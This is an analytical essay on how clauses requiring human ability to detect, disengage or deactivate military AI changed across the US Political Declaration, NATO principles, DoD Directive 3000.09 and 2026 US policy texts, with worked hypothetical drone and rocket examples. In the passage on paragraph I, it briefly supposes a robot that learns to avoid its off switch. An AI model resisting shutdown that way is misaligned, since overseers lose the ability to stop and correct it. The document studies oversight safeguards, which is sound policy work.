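### February: a stop, and other safeguards as well

The February clause, as Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted it, contained two duties. States should design and engineer military AI with the abilities the Department had promised in 2020, including the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems". They should "also" implement "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures. The words "also" and "other" mean that the second duty adds to the first.

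Suppose an army runs driverless supply lorries. Under the February clause, it needs a way to halt a lorry that leaves its route. A speed limiter and a fenced road would count towards the other safeguards, but they could not replace this ability.

The February clause also made an old ambiguity worse. The Department's sentence left it unclear whether the Department or its AI had the ability to stop a system. The State Department wrote that States should design AI capabilities "so that they possess" this ability, and "they" most naturally refers to the AI capabilities. Read literally, the clause requires the lorry to be able to stop itself, and a switch in the convoy commander's hand fits that wording poorly.

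### November: safeguards, such as a response, for example a stop

Paragraph J of the November *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures". It gives two examples, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond to unintended behaviour. It then lists disengaging and deactivating as examples of ways to respond.

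Without the words after "such as", paragraph J would still give a State the same basic duty to implement appropriate safeguards. On this strict reading, it is looser than NATO's clause. Both treat stopping as an example, but NATO committed its members to being able to take some kind of step, while paragraph J makes even the ability to respond an example. The army could therefore argue that its speed limiter and fenced road are appropriate safeguards, and that it needs no way to halt a lorry.

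A more natural reading is that the two abilities show what the drafters normally expected. A State whose systems had neither would struggle to call its safeguards appropriate. Only the choice of response would then be left to States, which would make paragraph J roughly as demanding as NATO's clause, though it uses "should" instead of "commit".

In the November version, the verbs "design and engineer" no longer apply to the ability to stop a system. They remain in paragraph H, under which military AI should have well-defined uses and be designed and engineered to fulfil them. The February version already had this as a separate measure, so the drafters did not move the duty to design for stopping into paragraph H. That paragraph covers only design for the intended functions.

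There is a practical argument for this. A country that buys its military AI abroad can't design a stop into it, but it can refuse to buy a product without one, train its crews, or restrict where they use the system. A buyer can therefore "implement appropriate safeguards." However, the November text does not mention exports. It also drops a February sentence that called on States to discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI, even though the seller is usually best placed to build in a stop.

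Another advantage of the verb "respond" is that it covers communication with other states. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, warns that an adversary could easily misread an AI failure, which could lead to unintended escalation. If a surveillance drone strays over a border because of a software fault, turning it round removes the drone but doesn't explain the incursion. A call to the neighbouring government might do more to prevent a clash. That call is a response under paragraph J, while the February clause mentioned only disengaging and deactivating.

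The new wording also resolves the ambiguity about who or what has the ability to respond. States implement the safeguards, but an operator, a separate monitor or the system itself can have that ability, so the convoy commander's switch now clearly counts as a safeguard.

### What became firmer

The February clause called for other safeguards only against "serious failures". The November version drops "serious", so a payroll program that regularly pays a few soldiers a day late now needs a safeguard suited to that fault. This widens the clause less than it seems, because the February version already required the ability to stop a system that showed any unintended behaviour.

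A change in the neighbouring paragraph on testing may matter more. Under the February version, systems that keep learning in service were to be monitored to check that "critical safety features" had not degraded. Under paragraph I of the November version, States should ensure that these features have not degraded, and monitoring is one way to do so, so the duty now covers the result as well as the procedure. If a stop mechanism counts as a critical safety feature, which is a reasonable reading, paragraph I addresses the problem of the warehouse robot that learns to avoid its off switch. A State would have to check that the switch still works and that the system has not learned to avoid situations in which someone would use it. But paragraph I protects only the safety features that a system has, and paragraph J no longer clearly requires a stop mechanism to be one of them.

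The November version also ties States more closely to its wording. Under the February version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, each State was to adopt, publish and implement principles for its armed forces, but it could have written those principles itself. Paragraph A of the November version calls on States to have their military organisations adopt "these principles". The February introduction described the list as "best practices", while the November introduction calls the declaration's contents "measures".

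Like the new wording of paragraph J, other edits gave States more discretion. Of the ten February measures that survive in some form, three contained "appropriate" in February, and six contain "appropriate" or "appropriately" in November. For example, States were to take "effective steps" to keep their use of AI lawful in the February version, and "appropriate steps" in the November one.

### The provision on nuclear weapons

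Two of the twelve February measures are missing from the November list. One concerned further talks among endorsing States. Most of it reappears in the list of commitments at the end of the November text, although Depp says the new version completely abandoned it. The November text omits the other measure, which called on States to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

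This had been the most prominent item in February. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* led with it and noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated a month earlier, did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons.

The official explanation is brief. At the launch on 13 November, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion" (cited in Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). Depp writes, without naming his source, that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The two accounts are compatible, since an official might describe such an objection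 as a need for more discussion.

Later events complicate his explanation. In September 2024, a summit in South Korea adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that contained the same words on human control. According to Su and colleagues, more than 60 countries endorsed it, only four of them nuclear-armed. Many States without nuclear weapons could evidently accept the words in that setting. They may have objected to the February version because it addressed every State as if it had nuclear weapons. They may also have changed their minds in the ten months between the two texts.

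The United States kept its own position. It had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. In May 2024, Fox News quoted Paul Dean, a State Department official, as saying that "we would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". Kahn thought a separate agreement among the nuclear powers "could be an easy win", because the three governments already followed the principle in practice.

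For governability, the most important word in the lost provision was "informing", because it extended human involvement to programs that advise leaders in a crisis as well as those that would carry out an order. The stopping clause offers little protection once an advisory program has given bad advice. The November version partly makes up for the loss with paragraph G, under which States should train users to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This training applies to every use of military AI, but it doesn't guarantee that a person takes part in any particular decision.

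The drafters also deleted a reference to human judgment, a change that has attracted less notice. In February, the measure on personnel called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". In November it called only for "appropriate care". The word "human" does not appear in the final ten measures. The introduction still refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and paragraph G to the judgments of trained personnel. Anyone who argues that the Declaration requires a way for a person to stop a system must now rely mainly on those two passages.

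Depp considers every change apart from the loss of the nuclear provision either an improvement or "exceedingly minor". That is too generous. He does not discuss the removal of human judgment from the declaration or the rewriting of the stopping clause. Both changes made the text weaker on whether a person can step in.

### Steene and Jenks on paragraph J

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, and Chris Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, give the fullest explanation of paragraph J. Of the two, only Steene helped develop the Declaration.

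They write that paragraph J covers "any and all" military AI, including systems unrelated to attacks. Lawful conduct can have unintended consequences, so an operator who has followed every rule may still need to step in. Safeguards can also operate at different stages of a system's life. A design review that catches a fault before the system enters service would count as a safeguard, even though nobody has stopped a system in the field.

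Steene and Jenks judge whether a safeguard is appropriate by the consequences of the failure it guards against. Serious consequences call for stringent safeguards, while undesirable but minor ones call for lighter measures. On this view, deleting "serious" makes sense, because in the February version the word determined whether further safeguards were necessary at all, whereas for Steene and Jenks seriousness determines how strong they should be.

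Steene and Jenks give only one example, an AI-enabled system that monitors a space-launch vehicle and makes it self-destruct. If a rocket heads for an inhabited area, breaking it up early can keep it from coming down there intact. They say the automatic system reacts much faster than people who watch the flight and send the command themselves, which gives a greater margin of safety. With invented figures, a rocket flying at 1,500 metres a second travels 150 metres if the system reacts in a tenth of a second, but 6 kilometres if a person takes four seconds.

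The rocket example brings back the automated disengagement that the Board had named in its clause and the Department had left out. It goes further in one respect than the Board's discussion, where Milo Medin's cut-outs were simple devices that monitored an AI. In the rocket example, the AI is the cut-out, and the rocket it destroys need not contain any other AI. Destroying the rocket is also irreversible, unlike commanding a drone to circle until somebody has checked what is wrong.

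The self-destruct system is also a military AI capability, so paragraph J applies to it. It can destroy a rocket that is on course or fail to destroy one that has left its course. In another hypothetical case, a rocket has two independent sensors. Each raises a false alarm in one in 1,000 launches and misses one in 100 real departures from course. Engineers can let one alarm trigger the self-destruct system or require both sensors to agree.

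| Rule for destroying the rocket | Chance of destroying a sound rocket | Chance of missing a real departure |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2% | 0.01² = 0.01% |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.001² = 0.0001% | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% |

Letting either sensor trigger the destruction is probably right for a flight near a city, because a missed departure could kill people on the ground. A false alarm is much worse when the flight is over empty ocean with a crew on board. Steene and Jenks's scale is therefore useful only once someone has decided which failure to fear more. An engineer who considered only the severity of the consequences would conclude that both flights need a stringent safeguard, but wouldn't know which one to build.

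The scale also leaves out how difficult a safeguard is to provide. Faulty payroll software may do only minor harm, but a way to pause it is so easy to add that there is little reason to go without one. It may be impossible to build a reliable way to call off a missile in flight, even though the missile may do great harm.

Steene and Jenks's commentary is valuable evidence of what one participant understood by the text, but it isn't part of the Declaration. Paragraph J uses the word "appropriate" but sets no rule of proportion. The two officials wrote to promote the Declaration and prompt discussion, and other endorsing States have not committed to the officials' interpretation. A government could accept paragraph J and still deny that an AI-enabled self-destruct system is a suitable safeguard.

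Official summaries of the Declaration also differ on deactivation. Steene and Jenks quote a description under which "high-consequence applications" should be capable of being deactivated if they misbehave. That is narrower than the February clause, which covered all military AI, but firmer than paragraph J. Vergun, writing for the Pentagon's news service after the November launch, used a very similar sentence that mentions detecting and avoiding unintended behaviour but omits deactivation. His article prints paragraph J in full further down, so the omission may have been just an editing choice.

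### Why the clause changed

Steene and Jenks comment on each paragraph of the November text but do not explain why the drafters rewrote the stopping clause. Depp gives the best general explanation, saying that most of the changes resulted from haggling with other governments over individual words.

The United States had good reason to negotiate, because no other country had publicly joined the February version by the end of October. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) had argued in April that Washington should work with its closest allies to turn its own statement into a shared one. Kahn and Depp both say that Vice President Harris announced 31 countries on 1 November, while Steene and Jenks say 32. When the State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 13 November, it listed 45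 governments in addition to the United States.

Twenty-seven of those 45 states were NATO members when the alliance adopted its AI principles in October 2021, so they had already accepted a clause that treated disengagement and deactivation as examples. If they wanted the Declaration to match that clause, the obvious course was to loosen the American wording in the same way.

The measure on bias supports this idea. The Department had promised in 2020 to take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, and the February Declaration repeated the phrase. The November version instead uses the phrase in NATO's principle, "proactive steps". Borrowing from NATO is a simpler explanation for the change than Depp's, which interprets it as a sign that States want to fix bias before it appears. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military site, quotes Horowitz as saying that the resemblance between NATO's principles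 and the Department's is "not an accident". If the drafters did borrow from NATO, they adopted the alliance's softer version of American wording.

NATO's text may have influenced paragraph J, but this is an inference. The two clauses have a similar structure, but NATO wrote of taking "steps" and the Declaration refers to the ability to "respond", so nobody copied the sentence directly. Several governments with weapons that they can't recall could have asked for this flexibility independently, or US officials could have wanted it themselves. The Board had expressed a similar concern in footnote 85 in 2019.

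### Critics and defenders

Most of the published criticism concerns the Declaration's legal force and reach. Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published on the day of the February launch. But he warned that any State, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Gizmodo made the same complaint in its headline, *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. Both responded to the February version, whose stopping clause was firmer than the later version's.

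Rosen (2024) raises a different problem in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*. Paragraph A mentions only "military organizations", which implies that the Central Intelligence Agency and other civilian intelligence services are not obliged to follow the principles. If such a service used AI to identify targets for the armed forces and its program began to mislabel houses, paragraph J would clearly cover the military system that received the target list, but might not cover the program that produced it.

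Important military powers were also missing. China did not join in November 2023, and analysts quoted in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought it was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own options. Russia and India were not on the State Department's list either, and neither were the NATO members Norway and Poland. Depp argued that talking only to governments that already agree amounts to writing down an existing norm.

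In the drafters' reply, Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "only a first step", to be followed by regular meetings at which States compare their practices. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* explains that the American approach aims to make the development and use of military AI safer, not to prohibit it, and that non-binding rules leave armed forces flexibility. The approach also rests on the view that existing international law regulates military AI adequately.

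Kahn adds that the Declaration covers much more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. The United Nations talks on those weapons leave out logistics, intelligence and planning software, which make up a large share of military AI. She calls the Declaration a confidence-building measure, an arrangement through which rivals share information and lower the risk of an accidental war. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the advance notice of large troop movements agreed at Helsinki in 1975. None solved the problem alone, but she argues that they reinforced one another.

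The comparison supports starting with something modest, but it fits paragraph J less well because the Cold War measures dealt with things the other side could observe. A government knows whether the hotline works and can check whether troops moved without notice, but it can't see whether a rival's drone has a working stop function. Rosen notes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon is using AI, since many systems can switch between modes without any visible change. Paragraph J can build confidence only if States say which safeguards they have adopted, and they have committed to giving only "appropriate information".

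A vague clause makes such reports less useful. A State that requires an off switch on every system and a State that requires none could both report full compliance with paragraph J. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the United States had hoped to define irresponsible behaviour in "far more granular detail" than the call to action from the summit in The Hague. But the November text is less detailed about stopping AI systems than the one the Americans started with.

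### Softer, or better fitted to weapons nobody can recall?

The February clause created a problem because, like the Board's and the Department's, it left no room for an AI-guided missile without an abort link. A government might quietly ignore that rule for munitions in its own policy, but it would be less willing to endorse an international text that its existing weapons violated. Paragraph J lets such a government say honestly that it can't stop the missile after launch and relies instead on testing, limits on targets and a senior officer's approval.

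Four invented systems show how far the change extends.

| System | February clause | Paragraph J, read literally | Paragraph J, as Steene and Jenks explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with a 20-second flight and no abort link | Fails | Passes if its other safeguards are appropriate | Passes only with stringent safeguards before launch |
| Rocket that only its own monitor can destroy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
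| Payroll program that nobody can pause, with a weekly check of payments | Fails | Passes if the check is appropriate | Probably passes |
| Armed drone that flies for six hours without a recall link, though one would be cheap | Fails | Depends on "appropriate" | Probably fails |

The missile example supports the drafters, but the payroll example doesn't, because someone can pause ordinary software with almost no downside, and a weekly check finds mistakes only after the money has gone. The armed drone is the most important case. Its flight is long enough for something unforeseen to happen and for a person to notice, and fitting a recall link would be easy. Under Steene and Jenks's approach, a State would find it hard to justify leaving the link out, since the possible consequences are grave. Under the text alone, the State could say that its testing programme is an appropriate safeguard.

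Paragraph J therefore suits the missile better but is weaker for almost everything else. It is uncertain whether this weakening was needed to win wider support. The Declaration had no public endorsers before its relaunch and gained 45 within two weeks of it, but the relaunched text also dropped the nuclear provision, and American diplomats had spent months seeking support. There is no public record of any endorsing government refusing the February stopping clause.

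The change also shifts the burden of argument from the State to its critics. Under the February clause, a State that fielded the drone without a recall link would have had to explain why it had departed from an agreed practice. Under paragraph J, a critic has to show that the State's other safeguards are not appropriate, which requires details of the drone's design and testing that the State may withhold.

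## What the principle has led institutions to do

When the Board proposed that AI be "governable", the Pentagon already had a rule on stopping weapons in Directive 3000.09, its November 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department published the first version of the Declaration, and the new edition reprints the governable clause in full. Senior officials must check that certain weapons satisfy the clause before approving them.

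The directive covers much less than the principle. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and everything that is not a weapon, so it applies to an armed drone but not a surveillance drone.

### Two editions of the weapons directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set several rules relevant to stopping a weapon. A weapon had to complete its attacks within the time commanders and operators intended, or else break off or ask a person for further input. It also had to come with clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", wording the department kept when it amended the directive in May 2017. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, could not pick new targets by itself if it was on an uncrewed platform and lost contact with its operator.

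*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the former official who led the 2012 drafting group, describes the 2023 edition as the policy's first major update. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core of the directive was unchanged. Both descriptions fit the stopping provisions, most of which remain, reworded, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

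| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an attack | Finish in the intended time, or break off or ask a human operator | The same, with limits on area and other conditions added |
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" this | They will provide "sufficient confidence" of it |
| Switching off functions | Clear procedures for trained operators | The same |
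| Lost contact with an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon may not select new targets | No counterpart |
| Correcting unintended behaviour | No specific provision | Tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| AI principles | None existed | AI in weapons must be consistent with all five |

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts, but it is also easier to meet. The new limit on area matters for weapons that search for targets. A drone that left its intended area but finished its attack on time would have complied with the 2012 provision on ending attacks but would violate the 2023 one.

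The lost-contact rule is the clearest loss, though its removal probably changed less than it seems. A weapon that picks its own targets whenever the radio fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 edition requires senior review of such weapons unless they fit an exemption. Under the 2012 edition, a weapon that broke the rule could also go ahead with senior approval. But the 2012 edition stated what a weapon must do when no person can reach it, and designers and reviewers now have to work that out themselves.

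The 2023 edition also changes "human operator" to "operator" in most places, which resembles the Department's 2020 change to the Board's clause. Here the change is harmless because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". The directive also still requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that the 2020 principles lack.

### What the governable clause added

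The 2023 edition of the directive requires the design, development, deployment and use of AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles, which it traces to a memorandum of 21 February 2020. Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions must pass two checks. Before formal development, three senior officials must verify that plans are in place to ensure this consistency. Before fielding, three officials must verify that the deployment and use of the weapon's AI will be consistent with the principles. These officials can refuse to let a weapon into development or service, whereas the 2020 press release set no penalty for a programme that ignored the principles.

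The governable clause fills two gaps in the older provisions. The limits on time and area address a weapon that cannot finish its attack within them, but not a drone that attacks a fire engine within the permitted time and area. The clause covers that case because its trigger is "unintended behavior". An operator might also be able to use the older procedures for switching off functions only before launch, while the clause calls for the ability to stop "deployed systems".

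It is unclear how strictly the Department interprets that phrase. The directive accepts "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further operator guidance, and classes them as semi-autonomous. If the governable clause required an abort link in every missile that uses AI, the directive's policy section would forbid some weapons that its glossary accepts. Withdrawing the remaining stock after a fault was probably meant to be enough, as it may be under NATO's clause. For a drone that searches for hours, that reading would give the governable clause almost no effect, and the directive does not specify which reading applies to which weapon.

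It also doesn't contain a measurable requirement for governability. Instead, it directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office, and the under secretary for research and engineering to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and for a companion document, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The AI office must also issue guidance on how AI-enabled systems can "demonstrate adherence" to both.

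The exemptions may do more than the clause to encourage human stops. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack can skip senior review if they target only objects and are "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can step in and end the weapons' attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2023 edition extends this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A contractor who builds a working human stop into a defensive gun can therefore let the programme skip two high-level reviews, but the three officials then never examine the stop. The Department's acquisition guidance must require the programme to document why it is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

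Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, although their AI must still be consistent with the principles. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The waiver covers the review and its checklist, but the waiver provision does not mention the separate paragraph that requires consistency with the principles. A weapon fielded under a waiver would still have to be governable, but no one at that senior level would be required to confirm that it was.

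### A drone goes through the review

A hypothetical drone can fly for six hours over a 30-by-30-kilometre area, searching for mobile missile launchers and attacking those it recognises. An image-recognition network identifies the launchers, and no operator selects the targets. The drone fits none of the exemptions, so its programme would have to go through both reviews.

Under the directive, a trained operator must have procedures for switching off the drone's functions. The drone itself must break off any attack that it cannot complete within the commander's limits, or request the operator's input before continuing. If the commander allows four hours and the whole 900 square kilometres, the crew may change shifts while the drone is in the air. The directive does not require it, but the programme would do well to name the operator responsible for each hour, so that someone on duty always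 knows that the shutdown procedure is theirs to carry out.

For the fire engine, the designers give the operator one command that makes the drone abandon its target and circle, and another that turns off target recognition for the rest of the flight. To give the operator time to use either command, the drone sends a picture of each target and waits 20 seconds before firing. The picture takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 9 seconds to recognise a fire engine, the command takes 2 seconds to travel back, and the drone obeys in 1 second. That makes 14 seconds, which leaves 6 to spare.

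The stop works on a quiet test range, but the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The programme therefore has to repeat the trial under jamming, the conditions for which the army bought the drone. If jamming stretches each transmission to 6 seconds, the sequence takes 6 + 9 + 6 + 1 = 22 seconds, and the drone fires 2 seconds before the stop would take effect.

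The designers could lengthen the wait to 30 seconds, but then more launchers would drive away. Or they could make the drone hold its fire until the operator's station confirms that it has received the picture. This is safest for the fire engine, but an enemy with a strong enough jammer could then protect every launcher in the area. The directive doesn't specify which design to use. The planned tests need only meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and the reviewers have to decide what that means for this drone.

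They also have to decide how many successful trials are enough. A stop that fails 10% of the time would still pass 20 trials in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about one in eight. If the reviewers want 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 100 uses, they need 299 trials without a failure, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Flying 299 sorties under jamming would be expensive, so the programme would probably run most of the trials in simulation and confirm a sample in the air. The directive encourages simulation for checking later changes to software.

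Those later checks matter because the drone will change. After the initial operational tests, any modification must be tested appropriately to confirm that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The operator's abort command is surely one of them. Before fielding the drone, the programme must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour seen in service. If a drone mistakes a fire engine for a launcher, they can retrain the recognition network and update the whole fleet. Reprogramming cannot replace the abort command, however, because it would not prevent the first mistaken attack.

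NATO's review board would have less to hold the same programme to, given the alliance's looser clause.

### What outsiders can check

The drone's review would take place inside the Pentagon, and outsiders have so far seen very little of how such reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the risks, though it credited the Department with being serious about having a policy. The organisation cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review set up in 2012. It also reported that a Pentagon official at a briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023 would not comment "on individual weapons systems".

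The finding is limited as evidence about governability. It predates the Department's adoption of the principles, so no reviewer could have applied the clause by then. "Not known" may also mean that the Department reviewed weapons in secret, or that it had not proposed any that needed review. But the finding shows that after seven years the public could not tell whether anyone had used the procedure, which is now the main place where officials have to check a weapon against the governable clause.

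Human Rights Watch also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs review at all. The 2023 edition only partly settles this. It creates a working group, with members from policy, legal, testing and AI offices, that can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval. The group advises when a military department or another part of the Pentagon asks, so a service that is sure its weapon is exempt doesn't have to consult it.

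### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, nearly three years after reissuing the directive, the Department set a different priority in an AI strategy that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and lists seven projects to set the pace (Department of War, 2026). One project is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

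The strategy's section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" addresses a different subject from the one the Board had in mind. It rules out models that developers have tuned towards an ideology at the expense of truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It gives the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. The strategy has a classified annex, but the public text has no provision on stopping a system. The public text also doesn't name the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, and so repeals neither.

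A ban on suppliers' restrictions removes one outside source of pressure on the Department to make its AI governable, though the Department can still choose to do so. For example, if a supplier's terms allowed its model to guide weapons only if a person could abort every attack, the Department would have to reject those terms or buy elsewhere, unless the law also required that a person be able to abort.

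Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove. That goes slightly beyond the text, which treats responsible AI under a separate heading. The strategy lists data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification" as blockers, as well as any other policies that slow experiments and fielding. For governability, the entry on testing matters more than the rhetoric about responsible AI, because only testing under jamming revealed that the invented programme's abort command came too late.

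The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles and the directive are both departmental policy, so this power appears to cover them. Under the directive, a waiver requires a decision by the Deputy Secretary and an urgent military need. The strategy mentions no such condition for the new board.

Some systems can be deployed quickly and still be tested thoroughly. The strategy calls for the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier releases four models a year and the Department requires 299 trials of the stop without a failure for each, it needs 1,196 such trials a year. For an agent that drafts supply orders, engineers could automate the trials and run them overnight. For the drone, the same number would take months of flying or require a simulator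 that the reviewers trust. The strategy pushes for speed in all systems, but a rule that distinguished between these two could keep office software on schedule without skipping the most important tests.

The strategy also asks the Department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI's behaviour matches what its users want. Accepting imperfect alignment makes a reliable way to stop the system more important, because an imperfectly aligned system will do unintended things more often. The Board drew that conclusion in 2019, but the strategy doesn't include it.

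The two policies place competing demands on the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The directive obliges it to turn the principles into testable requirements, while the strategy obliges it to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the drive for speed.

### When the AI acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the armed forces' official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried their report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

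A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement about current practice does not necessarily contradict the chapter, which is about the future. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which, according to the report, it does not supply.

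The shift would change what happens when the human does nothing, which would make the stopping clause much more important. Suppose an AI proposes 300 strikes in a day, 6 of them mistaken, and the staff have time to examine only half. Assume the mistakes are spread evenly and the staff catch every one they examine. If each strike needs approval, none of the mistaken strikes goes ahead, but 147 sound ones are left waiting. If the AI acts unless someone stops it, all the sound strikes go ahead and so do 3 mistaken ones.

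Under the old arrangement, a missing or broken stop function does limited harm because nothing happens by default. Under the new one, a person's only role after the system starts is to stop it if necessary. The Department's 2020 clause requires an ability to stop the system but does not require enough staff to use it. In this example, the staff could stop any strike they chose, but three mistaken strikes would still have gone ahead.

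### "Controllability"

On 5 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) orders these bodies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its nearest equivalent to "governable", a word it does not use, is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct the system when necessary.

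This definition has the same two-part structure as the governable clause, with monitoring in place of detecting and corrective action in place of disengaging or deactivating. It is looser in one respect than the five earlier stopping clauses, which all at least mention disengagement and deactivation. A logistics officer who corrects a program's orders one at a time has taken corrective action, even if nobody can pause the program.

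The definition is broader in other respects. It applies to the intelligence agencies, which the Declaration appears to leave out. It also restores "outcomes", which the Department deleted from the Board's list in 2020. Including outcomes helps with the two escalating patrol systems, which none of the five stopping clauses clearly covers. The 62 aircraft over the strait are an outcome, and a government that has to monitor outcomes has a reason to step in. The memorandum does not mention escalation, so designers would have to think of this case themselves.

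The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes this as a ban on doing so "without prior approval". None of the American versions of the clause since the Board's had specified who could stop a system, and the memorandum does so only by excluding the supplier.

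There is a good case for not letting suppliers switch off military software without approval. If a company disables targeting software mid-battle over a contract dispute, the commander loses control of it just as if it had malfunctioned. A remote switch held by a company is also a target for hackers. But the supplier may be the first to discover a fault. If a model update makes a program swap the digits in map coordinates, the company's engineers might see it in tests the day after release, while military users notice only when a strike hits the wrong place. Under the memorandum, the company has to ask before switching anything off. Agencies could reduce the delay by naming an officer in each contract who can give approval at any hour, which the memorandum neither prohibits nor requires.

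Officials are still working out what controllability will mean in practice. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. It also directs agencies to prioritize research on controllability. Like the 2020 principles, it creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Which of these texts still stand

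NSPM-11 expressly rescinds only National Security Memorandum-25, an earlier presidential memorandum, and its associated guidance. Neither NSPM-11 nor the January strategy withdraws the Department's 2020 principles. The 2023 directive reprints those principles and requires weapons to be consistent with them, so they have practical effect as long as that edition is in force.

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, which he must then review every year. Crowell & Moring thought this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline. NSPM-11 requires the new edition to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy of assuring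 controllable AI, but it does not require the Department to keep the 2020 principles or the procedures for switching off functions. After the update, the Secretary must also bring all other relevant policies into line with the memorandum, which gives him an opportunity to rewrite the principles.

American support for the Declaration is harder to judge from these documents, because neither mentions it or NATO's principles. NSPM-11 asks the Secretary of State for a strategy to engage allies, but the strategy concerns foreign AI that threatens the United States. The omission does not show that the United States has withdrawn its support, since a government can keep to a declaration without citing it in every memorandum.

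The 2023 directive is the kind of "appropriate information" that endorsing States have promised to release. It is public, reprints the clause, and names the officials who must check weapons against it, although it predates the Declaration and covers only weapons. The American texts of 2026 are only partly public. NSPM-11 is on the White House website, but both it and the January strategy provide for a classified annex. The Pentagon has not released the targeting doctrine, which deals most directly with people who monitor an AI that has already begun to act.
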